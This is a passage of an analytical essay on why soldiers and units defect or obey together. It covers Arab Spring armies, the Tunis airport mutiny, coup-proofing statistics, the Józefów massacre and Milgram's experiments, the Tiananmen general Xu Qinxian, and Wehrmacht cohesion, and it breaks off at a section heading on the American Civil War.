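| Egypt | Declined as a body to fire on the protesters, then took power | Resigned on 11 February 2011 |
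| Libya | Split, at first mainly between the east and the rest | Died in October 2011, after a civil war |
| Yemen | Split between rival commanders | Gave up power in February 2012 |
| Syria | Lost many men, but most formations held | Stayed until December 2024 |
| Bahrain | Stayed loyal | Stayed in power |

Egypt's generals kept their army together by having all of it change sides at once. The police had already fought the protesters in the streets, so the security forces were divided even though the army was not. In Yemen, General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar took his armoured division over to the protesters in March, while the Republican Guard stayed with the president, whose son commanded it.

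The best numbers come from Libya, whose army had more than 50,000 men before the uprising. According to figures that Stöver takes from Florence Gaub, 8,000 defected in the first month, and by June only 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers were left. The first 8,000 were about 16% of the army, but they came mostly from the east, where the revolt began, so some regions lost far more than others. The June figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't separate men who joined the rebels from men who went home or died.

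Whether an army is described as split can depend on whether the analyst counts soldiers or brigades. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad 2013) classes Syria's army as split, while Derek Lutterbeck's survey of how Arab rulers guard against coups uses it as an example of an army that forcefully put down an uprising. Both descriptions are defensible. The army lost a large share of its men to desertion and death in the years after 2011, but hardly any large formation went over to the rebels intact.

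### Three hours in Tunis

The Tunisian president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fell so quickly that a military court later questioned dozens of people about his last day in power. *Túnez, 14 de enero de 2011*, which Rebelión published in Spanish translation, reconstructs that day hour by hour from the court's file of more than 1,200 pages and draws on the French news site Mediapart.

At about 2 p.m., Colonel Samir Tarhouni, who commanded the police anti-terrorism brigade, heard on the radio that protesters were approaching Tunis-Carthage airport. His wife was working there as an air traffic controller. He phoned a former colleague there, who said there was no serious trouble but that the Trabelsis, the family of Ben Ali's wife, were about to fly out. Tarhouni asked him to hold them. He gathered eleven men, set off at 2:25 and reached the airport ten minutes later. He had no permission from his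 superiors at the interior ministry, according to Al Arabiya.

For more than two hours the brigade was on its own. At about five o'clock, Tarhouni saw helicopters bringing army special forces to the military airbase nearby. He put his men into defensive positions and telephoned Colonel Larbi Lakhal, who led the special unit of the National Guard. By Lakhal's account, Tarhouni told him that the Trabelsis were trying to escape and asked him to help stop them. Lakhal brought men who were supposed to be protecting the presidential palace. The commander of a third unit, the police rapid intervention brigade, soon arrived too. When a police chief came to negotiate, the three colonels wanted national television to film them handing the president's in-laws over to the army, but they did not demand that the president resign.

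Ben Ali was at the airbase, seeing his wife and children off to Saudi Arabia and planning to return to the palace. The head of his security, Ali Seriati, had just learned that two more units had joined the anti-terrorism brigade, and told Ben Ali he could no longer guarantee his safety in Tunis. Ben Ali boarded the aircraft with his family, and it took off at 5:47, less than three and a half hours after Tarhouni had left his headquarters.

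Some of this testimony is self-serving. Officers arrested Seriati that evening, and he was later accused of plotting a coup. General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, said that the defence minister, Ridha Grira, had ordered him to kill the mutineers and he had refused because it would cause a bloodbath. Grira denied even knowing about the hostages. But the times of the main events are fairly clear, and Lakhal described how he joined after another commander called and asked him to, so the case for contagion is much stronger than at Mosul.

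*When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, 2025) describes research by the sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin, whose explanation centres on Tarhouni's messages. He argues that large and persistent protests first made the regime's fall seem possible. Officers then looked for clues about what their colleagues would do, because they wanted to avoid a massacre and a fight within their own ranks, and because being the odd one out was dangerous. Tarhouni supplied those clues, some of them misleading. In Lakhal's version of the call, Tarhouni did not mention that he was acting without orders, so Lakhal may not have realised at first that he was joining a mutiny.

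Gallopin warns against treating the mutiny mainly as a symptom of old grievances, and the facts support him on how it began. The officer who made the first call had a relative at the airport, and might never have called otherwise. But the same protests had exhausted all the units for weeks, so their behavior also had a shared cause. At the palace, guards heard on the radio that thousands of people were coming to storm it, and some left their posts. Al Arabiya reports that when their colonel asked his superior for instructions, the superior advised him to hide. These guards were probably reacting to the expected crowd, whatever they knew about the airport.

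### Officers decide for units, soldiers for themselves

An army is more likely to change sides as a whole if the decision comes from the top. Albrecht and Ohl (2016) argue in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* that most accounts of uprisings overlook this because they treat the military as a single actor. In their account, a soldier ordered to suppress unrest can exit by staying in barracks or leaving the country, resist by fighting for the ruler's opponents or joining a coup, or remain loyal and use force.

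A commander receives the ruler's order first and decides whether to pass it on. His subordinates then decide whether to follow him. If he has turned against the ruler, they can join the revolt by obeying him, and the risk falls on anyone who stays loyal to the ruler. If the commander is loyal, a soldier who objects has to defy him or desert, and deserting is usually safer.

The two groups also have different interests. Stöver notes that the most senior officers often belong to the ruler's circle, while junior officers and ordinary soldiers have more in common with the public. He cites a case from southern Tunisia in 2017, when soldiers refused the president's order to defend an oil valve and protesters shut it down. Sharan Grewal, who had surveyed soldiers six months earlier, attributes the refusal largely to sympathy with the protesters' economic demands.

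In the 2011 uprisings in Egypt, Yemen and Syria, the size of the group that changed sides roughly matched the rank of the people who decided to leave. Egypt's top generals decided for the whole army. In Yemen, a general took his own division with him, so the army split between formations. Most Syrian commanders stayed loyal, and the soldiers who disagreed left singly or in small groups. The size of a defecting group is a poor guide to how much discontent there was, because a private who obeys a rebellious general may be content himself.

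Researchers also disagree about which kinds of disloyalty belong together. Albrecht and Ohl classify both joining the protesters and staging a coup as resistance. Stöver follows Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, who group desertion with support for the protesters but treat coups separately, because generals who seize power may start a new dictatorship. Egypt's army can therefore appear in one study as having sided with the people and in another as having overthrown its president. The two descriptions are equivalent for measuring whether soldiers failed the ruler together, but the difference matters to the protesters.

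### Privilege, kinship and distance from the crowd

Nepstad gives most weight to two influences on soldiers: whether they receive economic or political benefits from the regime, and whether they think it is fragile, which they judge partly by what foreign governments do. Bahrain fits both, since its soldiers had much to lose and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support the monarchy in March 2011.

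Egypt's army let President Hosni Mubarak fall even though it had large business interests. Lutterbeck finds that rulers who relied on material benefits or rival services, as in Egypt and Tunisia, did not get the repression they needed. This is probably because benefits tie an army to a ruler only if the army expects to lose them when he goes. Egypt's generals could expect to keep theirs. They governed the country after Mubarak, and in 2013 they removed his elected successor when, according to Stöver, they saw their position endangered.

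Tunisia's army fits the argument from benefits better. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes it as sidelined in Ben Ali's police state, which may explain why it didn't rescue him. But poor treatment can't explain why Tarhouni drove to the airport, because the mutiny began in elite units of the police and National Guard, forces that Ben Ali had generally favoured.

Lutterbeck thinks the strongest bonds between armies and rulers came from appointing people by family, ethnic group or religion. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy kept most of the country's Shia majority out of its forces, so few soldiers had relatives in the crowd. Syria's rulers belonged to the Alawite minority and relied heavily on Alawite officers, but many of the conscripts were Sunni, like most of the protesters. The army therefore had a loyal core, but other soldiers could still desert. In Libya and Yemen, parts of the army with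 ties to the ruler fought for him while other parts left. Recruiting this way can keep some soldiers loyal while also determining where the army will split.

Some rulers go further and recruit foreigners, as Bahrain has long done for its security forces. Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025), in *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies*, studied this practice worldwide from 1948 to 2015. Mutinies became more likely when a state began recruiting foreigners, which they attribute to local soldiers' fears for their pay and promotion. Once the policy was in place, it seemed to help, since civil and international wars were associated with more mutinies only in states without foreign recruits. They argue that foreigners take on some of the tasks that local soldiers most resent. Firing on a crowd could well be one of those tasks.

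A ruler can also create distance by moving troops. The Soviet army deliberately posted conscripts far from home, and China's leaders brought in soldiers from remote regions in 1989 after the first deployment to Beijing failed.

All of these explanations deserve some caution because, with only six cases and at least four plausible causes, an analyst who knows how each uprising ended can usually find a combination of causes that fits. Kinship best explains the 2011 cases, but it did not stop Syria's army from collapsing in 2024, when many of the same families were still in charge.

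### Splitting a force so that it cannot unite

Rulers who coup-proof their armies are in effect trying to lower the correlation between units. They set up rival services, discourage joint training, and choose commanders from different families or groups, who will find it hard to trust one another.

Suppose a ruler has a hundred battalions in one army, under a single general who has a 10% chance of turning against him in a crisis. If the general turns, the ruler loses all hundred battalions. Now suppose he divides the battalions equally among four services, each under its own general, and each general has the same 10% chance of turning, independently of the others. The ruler still loses ten battalions on average, but the average correlation between two battalions' defections falls from 1 to about 0.24, because most pairs of battalions now have different generals.

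The chance that the ruler loses all hundred falls from 10% to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one service turns against him rises from 10% to 34%. A united coup becomes very unlikely and an armed split much more likely. If the division also causes resentment that raises each general's chance of turning to 15%, the chance that at least one turns is 48%. The ruler might accept even that, because he would still almost never lose all four services at once.

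Dictators have reason to guard against coups more than uprisings. Stöver cites Milan Svolik's count of 316 leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means. Coups removed 68% of them, and popular uprisings or public pressure removed only 21%. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya built up parallel security services, weakened the regular army, and faced no coup attempt after 1997. In the 2011 uprising, a large part of that army deserted him.

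The calculation assumes that the generals decide separately, but in an uprising they may not. Tarhouni's first ally came from the National Guard, not the police. Three phone numbers and a crisis that affected everyone were enough for members of the two services to cooperate. Rivalry between services can still slow a mutiny, but it also makes accidents likely. According to Al Arabiya, the presidential guard had orders that afternoon to fire on any military helicopter that tried to land at the palace. *Remembering January 2011 with Light on Tunisia Army Abuses* recounts several rooftop battles in Tunis between soldiers and special units who had mistaken each other for snipers.

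### Why the force was split matters

Countries also divide their forces for reasons unrelated to coups. India has one set of forces to deter Pakistan and others to fight insurgents, and each needs different training. Dworschak calls this differentiation and argues that it makes defection less likely, because a force trained for its task expects to succeed, and soldiers prefer to be on the winning side.

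He tested this on 928 campaign-years, where each is one year of one campaign against a government, drawn from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. His measure of differentiation is

D = 2√j + Σs²

where j is the number of separate ground forces and s is each one's share of the total personnel. A country with a single army scores 3. Two forces of equal size give 3.33, and two that divide the personnel 90 to 10 give 3.65. Unequal sizes raise the score because a small specialised force is of little use against a large army that has turned on the ruler. Dworschak then allowed the effect of D to vary with the country's risk of a coup, which he estimated from its recent coups, the strength of its civil society and the legitimacy of its government.

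Where the risk of a coup was very low, defection became much less likely as D rose. For an otherwise typical country, the predicted chance of a defection in a campaign-year fell from 76% when D was 3 to 14% when D was 5. (A country would score about 5 if it had five forces, one with 70% of the personnel and the others with 7.5% each.) Where the risk was high, and governments were probably dividing their forces out of fear, the effect seemed to reverse. Dworschak estimates a 98% probability that D lowers defection when coup risk is low, but an 83% probability that it raises defection when the risk is high.

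The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Defections occurred in only about 22% of the campaign-years with data on them, so the predicted 76% applies to an extreme case that few real countries resemble. India accounts for all the highest scores, and the effect becomes somewhat weaker and less certain without it.

Tunisia's history supports Dworschak's argument. Under Habib Bourguiba, who ruled until 1987, the army was well funded, its three brigades trained together, and the interior ministry had separate forces for unrest. The army resented having to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984 but obeyed. Ben Ali kept the army small and poorly funded. Dworschak adds that the units that defected in 2011 were those least able to handle large protests, which is hard to reconcile with the defection of the elite brigades at the airport.

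Earlier studies had reached less favourable conclusions about dividing an army. As Dworschak summarises them, Marianne Dahl found that rival services made defection more likely, while Philipp Lutscher found that it was least likely when the force was moderately divided. Dahl's result may be partly a matter of arithmetic. In the example of the four generals, the chance that at least one would defect more than tripled, even though no general was any less loyal. Measuring only whether any part of the force defected therefore tends to make divided forces look worse, even if they lose no more soldiers on average. Dworschak's evidence that specialised forces defect less is more impressive because this effect would push the result the other way.

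### What larger counts can tell us

NAVCO, the dataset of campaigns that Dworschak used, records whether a government suffered a major defection in a given year, but not whether a battalion left or the whole army did. It therefore can't be used to count complete and partial defections separately. It also misses cases. Anisin (2022), in *Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, points out that NAVCO covers only seven of the 15 Soviet republics and reports defections in two of them, Georgia and Russia.

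Anisin looked at all 15 republics and found that subordinates had defected in 13 and commanders in three. By his standard, then, at least three of the five republics that NAVCO lists as having no defection did have one. But his standard is broader. It includes conscripts who failed to report for duty, some because of brutal hazing or ethnic hostility in the ranks, while NAVCO's covers major defections or shifts of loyalty.

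Anisin's counts suggest that Soviet forces broke up mostly through defections by soldiers rather than commanders. In at least ten republics, soldiers defected and no commander did. Some refused to repress civilians, some left after repressing them, and others stopped serving Moscow when their republics became independent. Anisin traces the defections, which occurred in 13 republics within a few years, to four separate paths. But the republics were all parts of one collapsing state, so they are not 13 independent observations.

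Mutinies over pay and conditions are a useful comparison because most never threaten the ruler. Escribà-Folch and colleagues cite global data showing 474 mutinies and 474 coup attempts between 1946 and 2018. Ordinary soldiers, not officers, led most of the mutinies. Even in 2012, the peak year, no more than one country in eight had a mutiny. Collective disobedience is therefore uncommon in any one year, but these totals don't measure how far each mutiny spread.

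### Bangladesh, Madagascar and Iran

In Bangladesh in the summer of 2024, police and other security forces killed hundreds of people during protests against Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. The army helped enforce a curfew in July. At the start of August its commander, General Waker-uz-Zaman, consulted his officers, and the army decided not to fire on civilians to save the government. Hasina fled to India on 5 August. As in Egypt, the army changed sides as a whole because its commander led it, while the police had kept shooting. Waker-uz-Zaman had held his post for less than two months, and being related to Hasina by marriage did not secure his loyalty.

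Madagascar in October 2025 looked more like Tunisia. Young people had been protesting for over two weeks about water and power cuts when soldiers from a unit called CAPSAT urged the rest of the security forces to refuse orders to shoot, then joined the crowds in the capital. CAPSAT handled personnel and administration, so it seemed unlikely to bring down a president. But it had helped the president, Andry Rajoelina, take power in 2009, and other officers may have remembered that when they decided whether to resist it. Within three days Rajoelina had left the country and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, had announced that the military was taking charge.

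Iran's forces held together during the protests over the collapse of the currency, which began in Tehran at the end of December 2025 and spread across the country. Security forces killed thousands of people in January 2026, and no large unit publicly changed sides during that month's crackdown, though some men may have refused orders or stayed at home without anyone outside hearing of it. Iran has a regular army, a police force, the Revolutionary Guards and the Guards' volunteer militia, the Basij, and a structure this divided might be expected to break. But the Guards have political power and large businesses that they could lose with the regime, and unlike Egypt's generals, they had little reason to think the protesters would let them keep either. The government also cut off the internet, which made it harder for soldiers to learn that others had refused.

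## Do ordinary units obey orders to kill civilians alike?

In July 1942 a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen received an order to kill most of the Jews in Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. Before they started, their commander said that some of them could be excused. Officers hardly ever offer this when they give such orders, so Józefów is unusually good evidence of what men do when they can refuse to murder civilians without much risk.

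*One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the day from judicial records, including the interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101 from Hamburg. Nobody had picked the men for their suitability as killers. Their average age was 39, most had been dock workers, truck drivers, salesmen or clerks, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. They had grown up before Hitler took power, and Hamburg was one of the least Nazified cities in Germany.

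The battalion reached the village at dawn. With tears in his eyes, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told his men to send the young men of the village to a work camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He added that any of the battalion's older men who did not feel up to it could step out. After a pause, one man did. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men stepped forward.

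In Granovetter's terms, this was a very short cascade. One man refused without needing an example, and about a dozen others refused once they had seen him do it and the major protect him. Nobody else followed them. When a sergeant later repeated the offer to some of the men on their way to the shooting, no one accepted.

Others got out of the shooting as the day went on. Several men asked a first sergeant for another job and he gave them guard duty, although their captain had refused the same request. Some stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. Others shot one or two people and then asked to stop, or missed on purpose until an officer excused them. Most of the shooters carried on until dusk. In *Ordinary Men*, his book on the battalion (excerpted in *The Montréal Review* in 2024), Browning estimates that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers.

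### Why separate refusals saved nobody

Even 20% refusing was far too few to help the villagers. Suppose each of 500 men decides independently and has a 15% chance of refusing. On average 75 refuse, and 19 times out of 20 the number falls between about 59 and 91. The commander therefore almost always has more than 400 willing men, far more than he needs to shoot unarmed people. If a hundred such battalions received the same order, all of them could carry it out.

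When the men in each unit decide separately, the units behave almost identically. The differences between individuals cancel out, just as the share of heads hardly varies from one set of 500 coin tosses to the next. Only a refusal that spread through most of the battalion could have saved the people of Józefów. Browning concludes that Trapp's offer did not matter, because the battalion, like any other unit, killed the Jews it had been told to kill.

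Excusing people may have made a wider refusal less likely. When a reluctant man went off to guard duty, the others at the shooting site had one fewer reluctant man to notice. In the following months the officers mostly left such men out of the killing, including the frequent hunts for Jews hiding in the forests. One excused man said that the officers wanted only "men" with them and that he was "no man" in their eyes. Those who had shot all day at Józefów found later killings much easier. As the killings continued, the battalion's firing squads included fewer people who might object.

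### Conformity or conviction

In *Ordinary Men*, Browning doubts that ideology or fear of punishment is enough to explain why so many men shot. Conformity and careerism were the two explanations that at least some of the men could discuss. One said he hadn't wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Another, who declined to shoot, said he had his own business at home and did not care whether his police career suffered. Browning also considers deference to authority, racism, indoctrination and the brutalising effect of war, and thinks each played some part but none is sufficient.

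The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen rejected this mixture of motives. According to Frydel's *Ordinary Men?*, Goldhagen thought the men had a single motive, a deep-seated German antisemitism that aimed at eliminating the Jews.

These explanations have different implications for whether the men failed together. If Goldhagen is right, the men's killing had a common cause that predated any order. Each would have killed even if alone with his victims, and a few refusals would have changed nobody's mind. If conformity explains more, each man's obedience depended on the obedience of those around him. If a captain and half his company had refused together, many of the others might have followed. Career ambition would act on each man separately, and might explain why some men with a livelihood to return to at home found it easier to refuse.

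We can't tell from nearly unanimous obedience alone which of these is right, or even whether the correlation is high. If a shared belief gives every policeman a 90% chance of obeying on every occasion, and nothing else links them, nearly all will obey each time, but ρ will still be 0. We could see the belief's effect only by comparing these policemen with men who did not hold it.

Some of the evidence counts against Goldhagen. Most of the men were bitter about Józefów and would not talk about it afterwards, which would be odd if they believed in what they had done, though a man can be disgusted by bloodshed and still approve of its purpose. The Germans also recruited Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians from prisoner-of-war camps, and these recruits did much of the most brutal work of clearing the ghettos. German antisemitism can't explain their behaviour, but they may have been antisemitic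 themselves, and joining was a way out of the camps.

The men's silence about antisemitism is very weak evidence about their motives. Interrogators hardly asked about it, and suspects had good reason not to volunteer it, because under German law a racial motive could turn a charge of manslaughter into one of murder. Beorn (2011) notes in *A Calculus of Complicity* that soldiers giving evidence after the war were often very careful to avoid any hint of racism for this reason. Later studies that Frydel cites look for an explanation in which both long-held beliefs and the pressure of the moment matter, which seems more plausible than either alone.

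### Three companies with one order

Trapp put the choice to individual policemen. Nine months earlier, in occupied Belarus, Major Alfred Commichau had in effect put it to three company commanders in his German army battalion when he ordered each of them to kill all the Jews in his company's area. *Ordinary Soldiers* (Prescott, Beorn and colleagues, 2016), a study for US officer cadets, describes what each of the three did.

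First Lieutenant Hermann Kuhls, a 33-year-old member of the Nazi Party and the SS, complied at once, but First Lieutenant Josef Sibille refused. According to *Male Bonding and Shame Culture* (2008), Sibille argued that the old men, women and children in his area were no danger to his soldiers, so there was no military need to kill them. When Commichau asked him when he would finally be hard, Sibille replied that in this case he never would. His company shot no one under this order.

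Captain Friedrich Nöll, whose company was in the village of Krucha, tried to avoid deciding. He ignored the spoken order to kill the village's Jews and asked for it in writing, hoping no written order would come. When one did, he asked for volunteers, and no one stepped forward. He then told his first sergeant, Emil Zimber, to carry out the order. Zimber read it to a platoon that had just returned from a night operation. The men were indignant, but Zimber told them that orders were orders. They shot the Jews in groups of four or five. Prescott and colleagues give the number of dead as 114, while Beorn, in an earlier article, gives at least 150.

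A superior would have found it hard to predict from their files which of these officers would refuse. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Case Study* lists Nöll and Sibille as First World War veterans in their forties. Nöll was a teacher who had spent four years in the SA, the Nazi stormtroopers, and Sibille was the local leader of a Nazi teachers' group. They served in the same battalion and received the same order in the same week.

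Behavior varied much less below the commanders. Nobody in Nöll's company volunteered to kill, but most of the platoon killed when ordered. Declining to volunteer didn't necessarily mean objecting. The company clerk recalled that most of the men were reluctant, but that some thought the order brutal and necessary. At least three men got out of the shooting. One asked Zimber in advance. Private Wilhelm Magel and a sergeant with a doctorate in theology fired without aiming, and Zimber let them go back to guarding the villagers. A local policeman then killed the person they had missed.

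Each company would probably have behaved differently under one of the other commanders who decided differently, so a few hundred soldiers in effect made only three decisions. Those three decisions also had a common cause. Two weeks earlier, the general responsible for the area had held a conference on fighting partisans, where speakers linked Jews with the partisans and a demonstration ended in the shooting of 32 Jewish civilians. Everyone in the battalion was under the same pressure, and two of the three commanders gave way to it.

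The case has weaknesses as evidence. Sibille's account of his refusal comes mainly from a letter he wrote to a prosecutor after the war, when Commichau was dead and couldn't contradict him, although the trial court relied on Sibille as a witness. Most of the testimony about individual soldiers concerns Nöll's company, because he and Zimber were the defendants. Historians and teachers also return to this battalion because its officers disagreed, so its refusal rate of one commander in three is probably much higher than normal.

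### What refusing cost

Some of those tried after the war argued that German soldiers could expect a firing squad for refusing orders. If true, this would largely explain their obedience. The judges at the Einsatzgruppen trial, which dealt with the leaders of Nazi mobile killing units, accepted the principle behind this argument. According to Facing History and Ourselves' *Obeying Orders*, they wrote that no court would punish a man who killed because someone was holding a loaded pistol to his head.

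The evidence that the threat was real is weak. Prescott and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 documented cases in which German soldiers, SS men or policemen refused to shoot Jews or Soviet prisoners. In 49 of them, nothing happened to the man who refused. Others suffered one or more minor penalties, including 15 reprimands, 14 transfers and three postings to combat units. One man went to prison. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum knows of no reliable evidence that the authorities killed any German soldier or policeman for refusing to kill civilians. Sibille's fellow officers apparently thought him too soft, but he suffered nothing worse. A lieutenant in Trapp's battalion refused to take part at Józefów, asked for a transfer home, and was later promoted in Hamburg.

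These 85 are only the documented cases, and men who expected severe punishment may not have refused. But thousands of former soldiers and policemen had a strong interest in finding an example of someone shot for refusing, since it might have helped them or their friends in court. The absence of a reliable case is therefore fairly convincing evidence that men were not shot for refusing.

Soldiers may still have believed they were in danger. The court that convicted Nöll in 1956 accepted that he had acted out of fear, possibly of looking weak or of being reported. But it found that he had faced no immediate threat and had known since the First World War that a soldier could refuse a criminal order. At Józefów, Trapp's offer removed most of the danger for the older men, but very few of them accepted it.

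The case of First Lieutenant Nikolaus Hornig suggests that the authorities worried more about refusals that could spread than about individual refusals. In November 1941 Hornig refused to help execute 780 Soviet prisoners and explained to his troops that the order was illegal. A court acquitted him of disobedience but convicted him of undermining his men's fighting spirit. He spent the rest of the war in the Buchenwald concentration camp, where he kept his rank and pay. This is a single case, but the distinction makes sense because the regime could easily do without one lieutenant's help but not his whole company's.

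### Two neighbours who refuse

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, directly tested how companions affect obedience in the early 1960s. He asked volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, whenever the man answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. When volunteers faced the experimenter alone, 26 out of 40 went to 450 volts. When they worked beside two actors posing as volunteers, who refused partway through, only 4 out of 40 did. In another version, an actor gave the shocks while the volunteer did a related task, and 37 out of 40 stayed to the end.

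The first two results can go into the earlier formula for correlation. Suppose half of all squads contain two men who openly refuse an order, and half contain none. If the other soldiers behaved like Milgram's volunteers, 10% of them would obey in squads with two refusers and 65% in squads with none. Their average obedience rate would be 37.5%, and the correlation between two of them in the same squad would be about 0.32. Some squads would then refuse almost entirely while others mostly obeyed, even if the men had been assigned to squads at random.

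Conformity may also help explain why the dozen at Józefów had so little effect. Milgram's volunteers saw both other members of their three-man team refuse, whereas Trapp's men saw about one in forty step out, then went to the village and the forest in groups where most men obeyed.

Researchers dispute how much of this would hold outside the laboratory. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people to continue. Many volunteers also doubted that the shocks were real, and the doubters were more likely to obey. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that those who continued did so because they believed in the study's scientific purpose, which would make them more like Goldhagen's convinced killers than like people who simply do as they are told.

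Later experiments have mostly confirmed the high level of obedience. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped his volunteers at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70% were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's volunteers. In a Polish experiment published in 2017, 72 of 80 people pressed the last of ten buttons. The influence of companions is less certain. When Burger's volunteers first saw one other person refuse, 63% were still ready to go on, which is not clearly different from the 70% who were ready without seeing a refusal. Perhaps two people have to refuse before others follow, or perhaps Milgram's result was unusually strong. Unlike soldiers, the volunteers in these studies did not have to live with one another afterwards.

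### The general who would not go to Beijing

The orders at Józefów and Krucha went to units of a few hundred men or fewer. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead a much larger force. He commanded the elite 38th Group Army, based about 90 miles from Beijing, where students had been occupying Tiananmen Square for weeks. On 18 May his superiors ordered him to send about 15,000 armed troops into the capital to enforce martial law. He told them that the protests needed a political solution and that he would not take part.

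Parts of this story had been known for years before a six-hour video of Xu's secret court-martial appeared online in November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. In The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025), two historians of the protests said they saw no reason to doubt the video. Wu Renhua, a third historian, said he had checked its details before posting it himself.

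The footage corrects some earlier beliefs about Xu. CCAS's *Ex-PLA Officer Speaks Out Against Tiananmen Event* summarises a former army lieutenant's account, in which Xu refused to move without clear written orders and checked himself into a hospital. According to the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he had entered hospital with a kidney stone two days before he received the order. He left his hospital bed to attend the meeting, and objected to the task itself. He told the court that the lines are clear in a battle, but that in Beijing good and bad people, and soldiers and civilians, would be mixed together.

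Xu's refusal was also more limited than his legend suggests. He testified that he thought the army should carry out the order but was unwilling to do so himself. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to the 38th's political commissar and said he could not command the operation himself. The next day, after a colleague pleaded with him, he said he would go with his troops, but by then it was too late. China's leaders cut off his contact with his officers and put someone else in charge.

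Under its new commander, the 38th became notorious for its advance into the city on 3 and 4 June, when its soldiers shot bystanders as well as people who resisted. The army as a whole killed hundreds of people, and by some estimates thousands. Xu received a five-year prison sentence, and in 2011 he told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had no regrets.

Some other officers were unwilling too. Seven commanders signed a letter opposing martial law, according to CCAS. Xu Feng, who commanded the 116th Division of another group army, kept his troops in the eastern suburbs and stopped answering his superiors, pretending his radio was broken. He ranked well below Xu Qinxian and made no statement of principle, but he kept his division out of the violence.

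Timing probably explains the difference. Xu Qinxian refused 16 days before the killing, so his superiors had time to find another general. Xu Feng disobeyed during the operation, and because his radio was silent, nobody could easily give his division to someone else. In Belarus, Commichau gave Sibille three days to comply but apparently never replaced him.

The trial also suggests that China's leaders wanted their generals to decide separately. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) had reported that the top commanders were summoned to headquarters to pledge their support. Wu infers from the footage that Xu, and perhaps other generals, received the order individually, so that they could not share their doubts. A general alone with his superiors doesn't know whether others would refuse too. One of those present recalled that the room went silent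 for about a minute when Xu objected.

### Who could have stopped the killing?

The policemen at Józefów could decide whether to shoot, but not whether the massacre went ahead. Only Trapp could have stopped the battalion. Witnesses saw him weeping over the order, but he carried it out. At Krucha, the company commander had the equivalent decision. A private there who refused to shoot could keep his own conscience clear, but he would at most delay his victim's death by a few seconds, until someone else fired.

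Differences between commanders can save lives when each is responsible for different people. Suppose a ruler orders a hundred companies to kill civilians, each in its own district, and each commander independently has a one-in-three chance of refusing. In about 33 districts the local company will not kill anyone, though the ruler can then send in a willing company from another district. If he instead sends all hundred companies against one crowd, about 67 will obey, and the other 33 refusing will give the crowd almost no protection.

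By this reckoning, four people in Commichau's battalion of several hundred men, the major and his three company commanders, could have kept at least a whole company from killing by refusing. Trapp's battalion may have had only one such person, since each of the men could decide only for himself. The 38th Group Army had thousands of soldiers, but there were 16 days to replace a reluctant general, so the decision lay with the few people in Beijing who could choose his successor.

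## Do shared beliefs, commissars and fear make soldiers behave alike?

Some soldiers stay at their posts because they believe in the cause, some because they don't want to let down the men beside them, and some because they expect to be shot if they leave. Each of these reasons can make soldiers act alike, but loyalty to comrades usually does so only within a squad or company. A belief taught to the whole army, or fear of the same secret police, can make even soldiers who never meet act alike.

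A weak correlation across a whole army can make total desertions vary more than a strong correlation within each company. Suppose an army has 10,000 soldiers in a hundred equal companies, and each soldier has a 5% chance of deserting in a given month, so that 500 desert on average. If the correlation is 0.3 between soldiers in the same company and zero between soldiers in different companies, the standard deviation of the monthly total is about 120. If the correlation is only 0.03 but applies to every pair of soldiers in the army, the standard deviation is about 380.

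### Comrades or conviction in the German army

The German army kept fighting until the spring of 1945, long after it had lost any real chance of winning. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht*, the sociologists Shils and Janowitz (1948) argued that Nazi convictions explained little of this. They thought the ordinary infantryman fought on because of his primary group, the few men he lived and fought beside, who gave him companionship and respect. His ties to them also helped explain when he surrendered. Shils and Janowitz made an exception for a hard core of convinced Nazis, as Fritz notes in his study of ideology in the Wehrmacht.

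In *Hitler's Army*, the historian Omer Bartov replied that most such groups on the Eastern Front did not survive long enough to hold the army together. A company in Russia could lose most of its original men within months, and strangers replaced them. He argued that Nazi ideology and harsh discipline kept the men fighting, and that ideology also drove them to commit crimes. By common estimates, the German authorities executed at least 15,000 of their own soldiers in the Second World War, compared with 48 in the First.

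The two sides relied on different evidence. Shils and Janowitz used interrogations of prisoners the Western Allies had captured, who had good reason to play down their faith in Hitler. Bartov concentrated on the war against the Soviet Union, where most German soldiers fought. But heavy losses don't prove that comradeship had disappeared, since men in combat can become attached to new comrades within weeks.

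Belief and comradeship were also hard to separate. Nazi leaders claimed that the trenches of the First World War had created a "national community", so a soldier who stood by his comrades could feel that he was serving the cause. Kühne reports in *The Rise and Fall of Comradeship* that German veterans credited both comradeship and devotion to their people. Peter Weidenreich, who drew on wartime interrogations, listed comradeship, fear, good leadership and faith in Hitler together, according to Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016). A soldier with several reasons to stay can lose one and still fight, so an army of such men may show few outward signs that they have stopped believing.

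### Companies of neighbours in the American Civil War

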